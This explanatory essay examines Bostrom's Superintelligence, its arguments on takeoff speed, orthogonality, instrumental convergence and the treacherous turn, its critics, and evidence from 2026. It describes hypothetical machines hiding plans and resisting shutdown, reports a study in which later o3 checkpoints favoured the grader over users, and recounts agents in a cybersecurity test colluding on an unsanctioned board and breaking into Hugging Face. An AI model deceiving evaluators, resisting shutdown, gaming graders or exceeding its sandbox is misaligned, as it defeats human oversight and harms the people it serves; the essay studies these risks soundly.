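At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined.

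In one of his examples, outside effort stays at a constant level c before the crossover, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly matching past progress in computing. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if the system keeps getting easier to improve, so recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI. Adding the system's own effort changes the equation to dI/dt = (c + I)I. At the crossover I equals c, so total effort is twice the outside effort alone. The next doubling takes about 7.5 months instead of 18, and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. Just before 18 months, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. At exactly 18 months the formula gives infinity, so some physical limit must intervene before then.

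The growth rate depends on recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that a machine twice as intelligent is also twice as hard to improve, growth is linear. This restates the objection to Good's intelligence explosion, that the gains may run out, in a form that somebody might be able to measure.

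Bostrom admitted that nobody knew how quickly AI would improve. He distinguished a fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, from a slow one lasting many years or decades. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or medium one.

### Why cleverness need not bring good goals

In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. That skill does not determine which goal a system pursues. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. He allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

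The thesis implies that a superintelligence could care about nothing except pi, but not that such a machine is likely. To show that it was likely, Bostrom argued that it is easy to write code that checks how many digits of pi a computer has stored and very hard to write code that measures human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry would choose the simple goal.

That claim looks dated because developers do not write a final goal into today's leading models. They train the models on enormous amounts of text and then reward some kinds of answers over others, and nobody can tell by inspecting a trained model what goals, if any, it has acquired. This change does not affect the orthogonality thesis, but evidence that a system would have a bad goal now has to come from studies of training.

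Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an odd goal would be dangerous. Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would help with almost any final one. A machine has a reason to preserve itself, because surviving lets it keep working towards its goal. It also has a reason to protect that goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would work towards something else. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also improve its chances of achieving the goal.

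These tendencies have exceptions. A machine might change its own final goal to make its promises credible to others. If it had rivals as strong as itself, its reasons for expansion would be more complicated, and Bostrom conceded that nobody fully understood them. Someone who knew that a machine would seek resources would still not know how it would do so. But a machine could have reasons to get rid of people without hating them, because they need food, land and energy, consist of atoms it could use for something else, and might try to switch it off.

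### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

In the book, Bostrom gave his mathematical machine from 2002 the sole final goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The goal looks harmless and seems to have a natural end.

Finding a proof may be hard, however, and extra computing power improves the odds. The machine therefore has a reason to acquire more computers, and then the energy and materials to build still more. It can't find a proof if people shut it down, so it also has a reason to prevent a shutdown and to hide its plans from anyone who could carry one out. If nothing stops it, it turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom called this kind of failure, in which the harm comes from the hardware built to find the answer, "infrastructure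 profusion".

The machine would keep working after it had the proof, because it could not be completely certain that the proof was correct. Bostrom made the same point about a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips. When it has finished, it still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate, so it counts again, reinspects every paperclip, and builds more computers to search for mistakes. Likewise, if the mathematical machine calculated a one-in-a-billion chance that its proof was wrong, reducing that chance would be its only remaining goal. It would build new hardware to halve the chance, however much that harmed everybody else.

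Requiring only a 95 per cent chance of success does not reliably help. The machine would then accept the first plan it found that met the threshold, and that plan might use all available resources.

This reasoning assumes a machine that gives no weight to its side effects. Bostrom accepted that a penalty for wide-ranging effects, or some special kind of motivation, might make it stop. He claimed only that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one. As in Wiener's bottle factory example, the request omits nearly everything that the person making it takes for granted.

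In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result does not test Bostrom's argument, because Claude was helping a person with a task, not acting as a superintelligence whose only goal was the proof and which had the power to take what it wanted.

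### Why good behaviour might prove little

Developers could try to avoid these outcomes by testing a system in a confined environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objected that good behaviour is useful to friendly and unfriendly machines alike, since release would serve the goals of both. A clever enough unfriendly machine will cooperate until human opposition can no longer stop it. He called the change in behaviour that follows "the treacherous turn".

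A test is much less informative if harmful systems can predict what the examiners are looking for. Suppose one system in ten has harmful goals and 99 per cent of the harmless systems pass. If 20 per cent of the harmful ones pass, a pass reduces the chance that a system is harmful from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of them pass because they can predict what the examiners want, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

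Bostrom illustrated the point with a story. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and each time engineers respond with smarter systems that have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Their statistical evidence is good, but it comes from systems too weak to deceive anyone. By the time somebody builds a generally intelligent machine, those who still worry have a long record of failed predictions, and large industries have a lot of money at stake.

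A machine might deceive its makers in this way without trying to survive. It might let them shut it down after an interesting malfunction, expecting them to draw a reassuring lesson and build a successor with similar goals. Or a machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy might give good advice for years, until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It might well understand that the sponsor did not mean this, but its goal is the sponsor's happiness, so it would take the sponsor's intentions into account only while the sponsor could still interfere.

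If a safe machine and a treacherous one would both behave well, no amount of good behaviour can refute Bostrom's argument. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a system's inner workings, or systems clever enough to pursue their own goals but not clever enough to conceal them. Bostrom thought that even inspecting a machine's inner workings might fail if the machine knew about the inspection.

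### A decisive advantage, and the lessons of the bomb

A machine with harmful goals is a much smaller problem if others can stop it, so Bostrom needed to show that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead to achieve "complete world domination". He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Most of the book's nuclear history appears in this part of the argument.

Bostrom first used the history of the atomic bomb to estimate how far ahead a leading AI project might be. The United States tested a fission bomb about 49 months before the Soviet Union. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the hydrogen bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival ranged from one to 60 months. If AI projects have similar gaps and a takeoff lasts weeks, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts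 decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

Even a takeoff of one year might be enough for one project to finish well ahead of its rival. If each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a project that starts six months ahead will finish three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top.

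The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 then served as a test of whether a leader would exploit such an advantage. Some prominent intellectuals, including the mathematician John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell, advocated launching or threatening a first strike to prevent a Soviet bomb, though Russell later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. The Baruch Plan was a gentler proposal, under which the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

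The monopoly therefore ended without anybody taking over the world, but Bostrom argued that what restrained people might not restrain a machine. A state will not normally gamble all its territory on a small chance of a much larger one. Its leaders have moral scruples and doubts about the outcome, and conspirators worry that their allies will betray them next. World conquest by nuclear war would also have done terrible harm. A single machine with an unlimited goal and much better technology might have none of these reasons to hold back.

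That reply deals with the machine's motives better than its means. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the argument, lists as a separate premise that the machine has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring all the Earth's resources under its control. Bostrom supported this from human history, in which brains slightly better than other animals' eventually led to spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. But that took many generations of people with hands, mines and workshops. A new mind without these would have to acquire them, or persuade people to act for it, before it had any decisive advantage.

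### One chance, and a race to take it

If a superintelligence did gain such an advantage, its makers could not correct a mistake. Bostrom observed that the number of such failures will be either zero or one. He therefore thought people must solve the control problem in advance, unlike most engineering problems, where people can learn from failures.

Bostrom divided possible solutions into two classes. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it or building in tripwires. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Confinement meets the difficulty Vinge had described, since a confined machine is of little use if people never take its advice. Motivation selection is difficult because goals are hard to state without loopholes. Bostrom imagined a machine told to make people smile, which paralyses their faces in permanent grins. If it is forbidden to touch the facial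 muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

Competition would leave less time to find anything better. In a simple model that Bostrom discussed, several teams race to build the first superintelligence, and any effort a team puts into safety slows it down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that puts the least effort into safety wins. Each team then has a reason to do slightly less than the others, and the only stable outcome is that no team puts any effort into safety. Larger differences in capability reduce the danger, because a small cut in safety effort is less likely to change who wins. Having more teams increases the danger and so, on average, does better information about who is ahead. A team that knows it is ahead can be more careful, but teams that know they are close together or behind take more risks.

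Bostrom used the Manhattan Project as an example of a race with no serious opponent. The Allies would probably have built the bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that Germany was close to one. The United States also shared the project with Britain and Canada but concealed it from its Soviet ally, from which Bostrom concluded that governments probably need to build trust before they can cooperate on something this important to their security. He proposed that developers adopt the norm that superintelligence should be only for the benefit of all humanity, and that they do so early, while nobody knows who will win.

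### Children with a bomb

Bostrom used the bomb again near the end of the book, as a metaphor. Facing an intelligence explosion, he wrote, people are "like small children playing with a bomb". In a longer excerpt on the quotation site Quotewise, he says that people are too immature for the power of what they are playing with, and that they will not be ready for superintelligence for a long time. They do not know when the bomb will go off, though they can hear it ticking faintly. Chace's review of the book quotes the advice that follows, which is that the sensible thing would be to put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and get help.

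The image fits the argument about timing fairly well. The children are in danger because they have the bomb before they are old enough to handle it, much as the danger in the seven premises comes from having superintelligence before the control problem is solved. The image is not a comparison with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom also did not rank superintelligence against nuclear weapons where he relied most on nuclear history, in his chapter on decisive advantage and his discussion of races. There he used the bomb as a precedent for how governments behave when a powerful new technology is within reach. He came closest to a ranking in the preface, where he wrote that superintelligence was quite possibly "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". "Ever" includes the nuclear age, so Khatchadourian had some basis for the sentence about a danger exceeding "even nuclear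 weapons". But Bostrom was describing the importance and difficulty of a challenge, he qualified the claim with "quite possibly", and he did not compare probabilities or deaths.

Bostrom took nuclear war seriously. Khatchadourian found that two conference rooms at Bostrom's Oxford institute were named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers remembered for preventing nuclear disasters. Bostrom said they might have saved more lives "than most of the statesmen we celebrate on stamps".

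### Evidence from 2026

Bostrom had no powerful AI systems to examine in 2014. Researchers now have some evidence on two of his premises: that AI would speed up AI research, and that a capable system's goals might differ from its makers' intentions.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 made an argument about the dangers of automated research, relying partly on a survey of how its model was being used. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating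 all of it.

For its later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used internal company data as well as a survey. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

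This is good evidence for the feedback that Good and Bostrom expected, but it does not show that Anthropic has reached the crossover. As a rough calculation, suppose that the pace has risen from 1 to 2, that contributions simply add up, and that AI contributed almost nothing in the earlier period. If AI accounts for 0.7 of the increase, people, money and extra computing account for the other 1.3 of the present pace, and AI's share is about a third. Its share could be larger if improvements have become harder to find. A single doubling is also too little evidence to tell whether the pace will keep rising. AI may help most on tasks with a clear measure of success.

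The evidence gives less support to the idea of a decisive advantage. If the pace of progress takes a year to double, competitors have time to copy methods, hire staff and buy chips, and several companies now have models of similar ability. Bostrom's cyclist analogy is a reason not to rely on this, since two riders can be close together all the way up the hill and still separate once the leader starts down the other side.

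*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects a model's goals. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's behaviour, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then compared whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

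Every version of the model came from the same training run, so the shift is hard to attribute to a different model or different training data. With more training, the model moved towards the grader's wishes and away from those of the people it was meant to serve. Bostrom had described a much more extreme form of this, in which a machine trained to seek reward gains enough power to seize control of the reward itself. The researchers also had to put the conflicting beliefs into the model, and they left out the safety training that developers would normally add. Their experiment supports the claim that training can produce unintended motives, but it does not show that the model had a fixed final goal or planned to conceal one.

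Something closer to instrumental convergence happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Nobody had given them a goal that required a break-in, but access and information were still useful to them.

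Unlike an agent making a treacherous turn, these agents broke the rules while people could still discover and stop them. This is mildly reassuring, because developers may get warnings before a system is too strong to control. The reassurance is limited because a system that had successfully waited to break the rules would not be among the known cases.

### Bostrom's later views

In 2014, Bostrom thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive within the century and did not claim that a breakthrough was near. By August 2026, he had written on his home page that its arrival was "presumably not very far off" and that keeping up with events risked becoming a full-time occupation.

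That remark does not show whether he now thinks catastrophe is more or less likely. A shorter wait leaves less time to solve the control problem, but he might also have become more hopeful about solving it. His more recent subjects do not show this either. His 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, assumes that things have gone well and considers what would give people's lives meaning if technology had solved their practical problems. He has also written about AI systems that might deserve moral consideration and political rights. Both interests were already present in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote about greatly extended human lives and the possibility that a machine might create and destroy trillions of conscious simulated minds.

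## How Superintelligence was reviewed, and the philosophical objections to it

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It sold very well for a dense book from a university press, ranking 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Khatchadourian reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it an important work. Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read about the risks of AI. Impett wrote in *Prometheus Wired*, an essay in the *New Left Review*, that since the book's success, public debate about humanity's self-destruction has increasingly extended beyond nuclear war and ecological catastrophe to AI.

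### Colleagues who feared nuclear war more

In *The Guardian*, Caspar Henderson reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues thought nuclear war and future weapons made with nanotechnology or biotechnology were greater threats to humanity than superintelligence. The remark is repeated without their names, and it is unclear whether they meant that nuclear war was more likely or that it would be worse. They probably meant more likely, since a hostile superintelligence would presumably be harder to survive. Bostrom's own 2002 ranking was similar, except that he placed engineered germs below superintelligence.

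Two years later, Thornhill's *Financial Times* profile, *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?* (2016), reported a similar disagreement. Bostrom's institute put runaway AI at the top of its list of threats, but an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and did not want to criticise him publicly said that it "would not even be in the top 10". The academic did not mention nuclear war, and called superintelligence a problem for the second half of the century. That timing is a reason to deal with other threats first, but superintelligence could still be the largest danger even if it is fifty years away.

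### The reviews

Most newspaper reviewers thought the book speculative but worth taking seriously. Clive Cookson, the science editor of the *Financial Times*, found some of the language opaque but was convinced the risk was large enough for society to start thinking about how to give future machines good values. Tom Chivers, in *The Daily Telegraph*, called it a hard read but a rewarding one. *The Economist* noted that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on speculation built on plausible conjecture, but thought the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking even if it seemed remote. Henderson pointed out that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that similar expectations had failed in the 1960s, but he advised against dismissing the possibility.

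Ronald Bailey was more convinced. In Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he wrote that Bostrom "cogently argues" that superintelligence is humanity's most important challenge ever, though Bostrom had said only that it "quite possibly" is. Bailey criticized Bostrom's discussion of remedies. He thought Bostrom had been too quick to dismiss joining human brains to computers, since the human part might supply the goals. He also doubted that rival states and companies would all adopt Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit everybody.

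The academic reviews varied more. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the book "terribly important" in a review that he translated from Swedish for his blog (Häggström 2014). In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) thought that Bostrom had refuted the view that people could ignore the risks of AI for now, but had offered few concrete proposals for governing AI. Sheldon Richmond, writing in the journal *Philosophy*, took the book's real message to be about moral philosophy: philosophers have never agreed on which values are ultimate, so nobody knows what to teach a machine.

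Wilson (2017), in a review for *Information Research*, objected that Bostrom tended to project consequences from assumptions that had little evidence. Wilks went further in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, calling superintelligence an unsubstantiated hypothesis that belonged more to science fiction than to AI. His claim that Bostrom "so confidently predicts" the end of civilisation is unfair, because the book warns readers that many of its points are probably wrong.

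Bostrom told Thornhill that his critics tended to fall into two camps. Some thought the control problem would be easy or would never arise, while others thought nobody could ever solve it. He observed that neither camp saw any need to work on the problem now.

### Searle on machines without motives

The philosopher John Searle, who died in September 2025 according to Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), was known for the "Chinese Room" thought experiment. In it, a man in a room follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle thought that computers likewise process symbols without understanding them.

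Searle applied this view to Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014. He argued that a machine's computation, like money or marriage and unlike mountains or molecules, exists only because of people's attitudes, since electrical states count as a calculation only if conscious people treat them as one. In a later exchange there with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book he had reviewed together with Bostrom's, he wrote that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges also depends on conscious minds.

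Searle concluded that people need not fear computers setting out to destroy them for reasons of their own, "because the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". Ned O'Gorman quotes this in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014). Searle did not rule out conscious machines. He allowed that engineers might one day build an artificial brain that duplicated what a human brain does, just as an artificial heart pumps blood while a computer model of a heart does not.

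The best reply came within weeks from Hibbard (2014), who argued in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian whether or not it is conscious. Hibbard added that many of the dangers of superintelligence involve no malice. For example, a machine might alter the people whose approval it was supposed to earn.

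Searle accepted that an unconscious computer can fly aircraft and win at chess, and that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised. He insisted that consciousness was necessary only for real malice, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice. The information in a machine may exist only for someone who interprets it, but the machine can still act when nobody is there, as a thermostat does when it turns on the boiler in an empty house.

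Searle's objection depends on what "goal" means in the orthogonality thesis. If a goal has to be a conscious desire, the thesis does not apply to today's computers. If a goal is whatever outcome a system steers towards, the objection leaves all of Bostrom's premises intact. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so whether or not they wanted anything in Searle's sense. His view matters more for Bostrom's worry about conscious simulated minds, because if Searle was right, mere simulations would not be conscious and so would not suffer.

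O'Gorman accepted that computers have no inner life but was not reassured, because people already treat computers as though they had one. Other philosophers continued to argue about Searle's review. Pietarinen, in *What Your Computer Still Can't Know*, claimed to refute Selmer Bringsjord's rebuttal of Searle's arguments against Bostrom and Floridi.

### Lanier on AI as a religion

In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to news reports of Musk's and Hawking's warnings. He admired the techniques of AI and had worked on some of them, but he objected to the mythology around them. He thought technical people who had rejected traditional religion were re-creating it, with an end of days and a supreme being that they regarded with terrified awe.

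Lanier thought this myth did economic harm. Machine translation matches new documents against an enormous number of examples by human translators, and it needs fresh examples every day as language changes. The companies do not pay the translators for these examples. Lanier argued that presenting the service as a freestanding intelligence hides the translators' contribution. He compared the translators to people who built pyramids for a god but in practice served an elite. A year later he told Khatchadourian that the whole dispute was "really about religion".

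A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Fear of nuclear war also involves an end of days, yet nuclear weapons are real. The resemblance is a good reason to ask whether people believe in superintelligence because they want to, but it does not identify a false premise in Bostrom's argument.

Another of Lanier's arguments does address the premises. He imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that kill people. In one version terrorists or disaffected teenagers make them, and in another an AI does. Lanier saw no important difference between the two cases, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He thought society should work out how to control such devices, and that worrying about the algorithm was a way to avoid that political problem.

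By the same reasoning, a nuclear arsenal is dangerous whoever has the launch codes, and guarding it well protects against both people and machines. This challenges a weakly supported part of Bostrom's case, the claim that a new mind could acquire the physical means to dominate everybody else. But who controls the drones still matters, because police can deter or arrest teenagers, whereas a superintelligence would look for any actuator its opponents had forgotten to guard and might persuade people to act for it. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm was good enough to run the drones "for the time being", a limitation that applied in 2014 and might not last.

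### Pinker on intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker took part in the Edge discussion of Lanier's talk and returned to the subject in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it does not determine what that end is. People associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because humans evolved both through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design machines for particular purposes and do not need to give them a desire for power.

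Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they disagree about what follows from it. Bostrom would reply that, because of instrumental convergence, his mathematical machine would still seek computers and energy even though it has no desire for power. Pinker's argument works against the conquering robots of fiction, but it does not rule out this machine.

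His second objection was that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism in *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014), disputing Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. They were at least partly right. Today's models usually interpret loosely worded requests as intended, and several of Bostrom's examples, such as the machine that paralyses faces into grins, involve a literal-mindedness that those models mostly lack.

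But a machine can understand a request without acting on it. Bostrom's machine with the electrodes knows that its sponsor would object. The later versions of OpenAI's o3 in the 2026 experiment had information about what their users or developers wanted but still sided with the grader more often. Pinker's point about evolution is also weaker for systems trained through reward, because this training can produce tendencies that no engineer chose.

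### Cegłowski's reasons to distrust the whole argument

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk at a web conference in Zagreb, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski began with the fear that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. He called this a legitimate concern and presented the intelligence explosion as the same kind of worry about a runaway reaction. But he rejected the argument for an intelligence explosion, which he found "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions", according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

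One of his reasons was that intelligence is not a single quantity that somebody can increase. Stephen Hawking was brilliant but could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. This counts against stories in which a machine can persuade anybody to do anything. But people do get cats to the vet, even when the cats resist, by using gloves, closed doors and sometimes sedatives. A superintelligence could likewise achieve its goals by means other than persuasion.

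The economist Robin Hanson made a more careful version of the point, which Brundage quotes. Hanson wrote that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". One project would therefore struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. This objection counts more against the idea that one project could gain a decisive advantage than against the idea that advanced AI is dangerous. Large models trained on general text have since improved at many tasks at once, contrary to what Hanson's view suggests, but several companies have made that progress in parallel, much as he expected.

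Cegłowski also complained that AI risk was like string theory for programmers, fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was a fair description of most of the subject in 2016, but it no longer is, because researchers can now test whether training gives a model motives its makers did not intend. AI still has no equivalent of the atmosphere calculation, in which physicists could work out from known reactions whether a fire would sustain itself.

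His other complaints were about how the idea affects people who accept it. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), he described living in California, where a rich technology industry did nothing for the poor people around it. He argued that someone committed to superintelligence has to think AI research more important than malaria, war or starving children, because trillions of future beings are at stake. If a project has one chance in a billion of saving a quadrillion future lives, for example, its expected benefit is a million lives. That is more than almost any charity could promise, even if somebody made up the one-in-a-billion figure.

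This is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Bostrom did reason this way, and told Thornhill that preventing a future catastrophe would do far more good than solving present problems such as cancer or extreme poverty. But his case for studying the control problem does not need such numbers. He said in the same interview that some of the work would make sense whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive would justify a lot of research, even without counting future beings.

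### Thorstad on growth that runs out

Doubts about the intelligence explosion date back to Good's paper. Brundage collected several recent doubts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that a "wall" of complexity might limit both machines and people. Bengio thought this might also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

A much fuller case came from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. For the sake of argument, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. A claim that unusual needs very good evidence, he argues, and most of the evidence points the other way:

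- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck is enough to slow a process down. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.
- Hardware is running into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
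- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

Rapid growth can also stop without warning. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that, when extrapolated, gave an infinite number of people by 2026.

The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with the principle that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was not much more intelligent than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much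 worse at designing machines.

Thorstad disputes Bostrom's model in which a system's capability doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. Bostrom said this rate was roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. But the effort was not constant, since the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, was rising, while the model requires it to fall.

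That figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. His recalcitrance is the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement, and if transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort needed for a doubling rose only eighteenfold, so recalcitrance still fell steeply. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still imply an intelligence explosion.

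Thorstad's claim about performance is therefore much more important. If each doubling of hardware adds only one fixed step of ability, then each step takes about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. A machine whose research effort grows only in proportion to its ability will eventually fall behind the effort required. The disagreement depends on how to measure intelligence. Even Thorstad's chess example is ambiguous, because ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds.

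Without an agreed measure, people can weigh the same considerations differently. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined six arguments by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that runaway growth was possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy reached similar conclusions but thought runaway growth was more likely. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic is evidence of acceleration, at least on well-specified tasks. Thorstad could fairly answer that he never denied that growth can speed up for a while. But a limit of ten times the normal speed would still allow ten years of research in one year.

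### What is left without an explosion

If Thorstad is right, Bostrom can't claim that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and he loses most of his reason to expect one project to dominate. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't depend on speed, and neither does the worry that a system might behave well until it is strong enough not to. Thorstad commends other writers, such as Joe Carlsmith, for building arguments for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they face three extra difficulties.

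A slower rise gives rivals time to compete and humanity time to react. This is a serious point, but it depends on the rivals' machines acting in humanity's interest. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share the same faults. Thorstad also argues that a more distant danger is less urgent, because early safety work may not apply to later technology. This argument was stronger when human-level AI seemed many decades away.

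Thorstad's remaining objection concerns nuclear weapons. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's near-magical powers with ordinary ones such as hacking, money, influence and access to weapons. Thorstad answers, citing Ord, that experts increasingly agree that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that a rogue AI could fire missiles is therefore not enough to show that it could cause such a catastrophe.

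A machine that started a nuclear war and did nothing more would cause a disaster no worse than a nuclear war. For AI to be a more severe threat than nuclear weapons, it would also have to keep acting against the survivors or permanently prevent their recovery. Bostrom's superintelligence could do that. Anyone who makes the same claim about a weaker machine still has to explain how it would keep running after destroying the power stations and factories it relied on.

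Thorstad was still making his case in October 2025, when he recorded *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with Into AI Safety. According to Into AI Safety, he would rather people worked on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

Defenders of the risk argument have also questioned its usual form. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who think critics misread the argument as a single story in which every step must happen. Seven independent steps with an 80 per cent chance each would give only a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a good objection to any step would lower it further. If there are instead three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance, the total is 27 per cent, and ruling out one route completely still leaves 19 per cent.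 An intelligence explosion would then be one route among several, and Thorstad's objections would rule out only that one. However, the routes are unlikely to be fully independent, because most of them require a machine that people cannot stop.

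## Elon Musk's 2014 comparison with nuclear weapons, and how press and public took it

### The tweet

On 3 August 2014, a few weeks after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* also quotes a less well-known tweet from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do, so Musk was worried that machines would supersede people, which could happen without anything like a war.

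Thousands of people shared or favourited Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Some of the press made his claim stronger. On 4 August, Newcomb (2014) told ABC News readers in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear war was not what Musk feared most. Musk had written that AI was "potentially" more dangerous, and had not ranked his fears.

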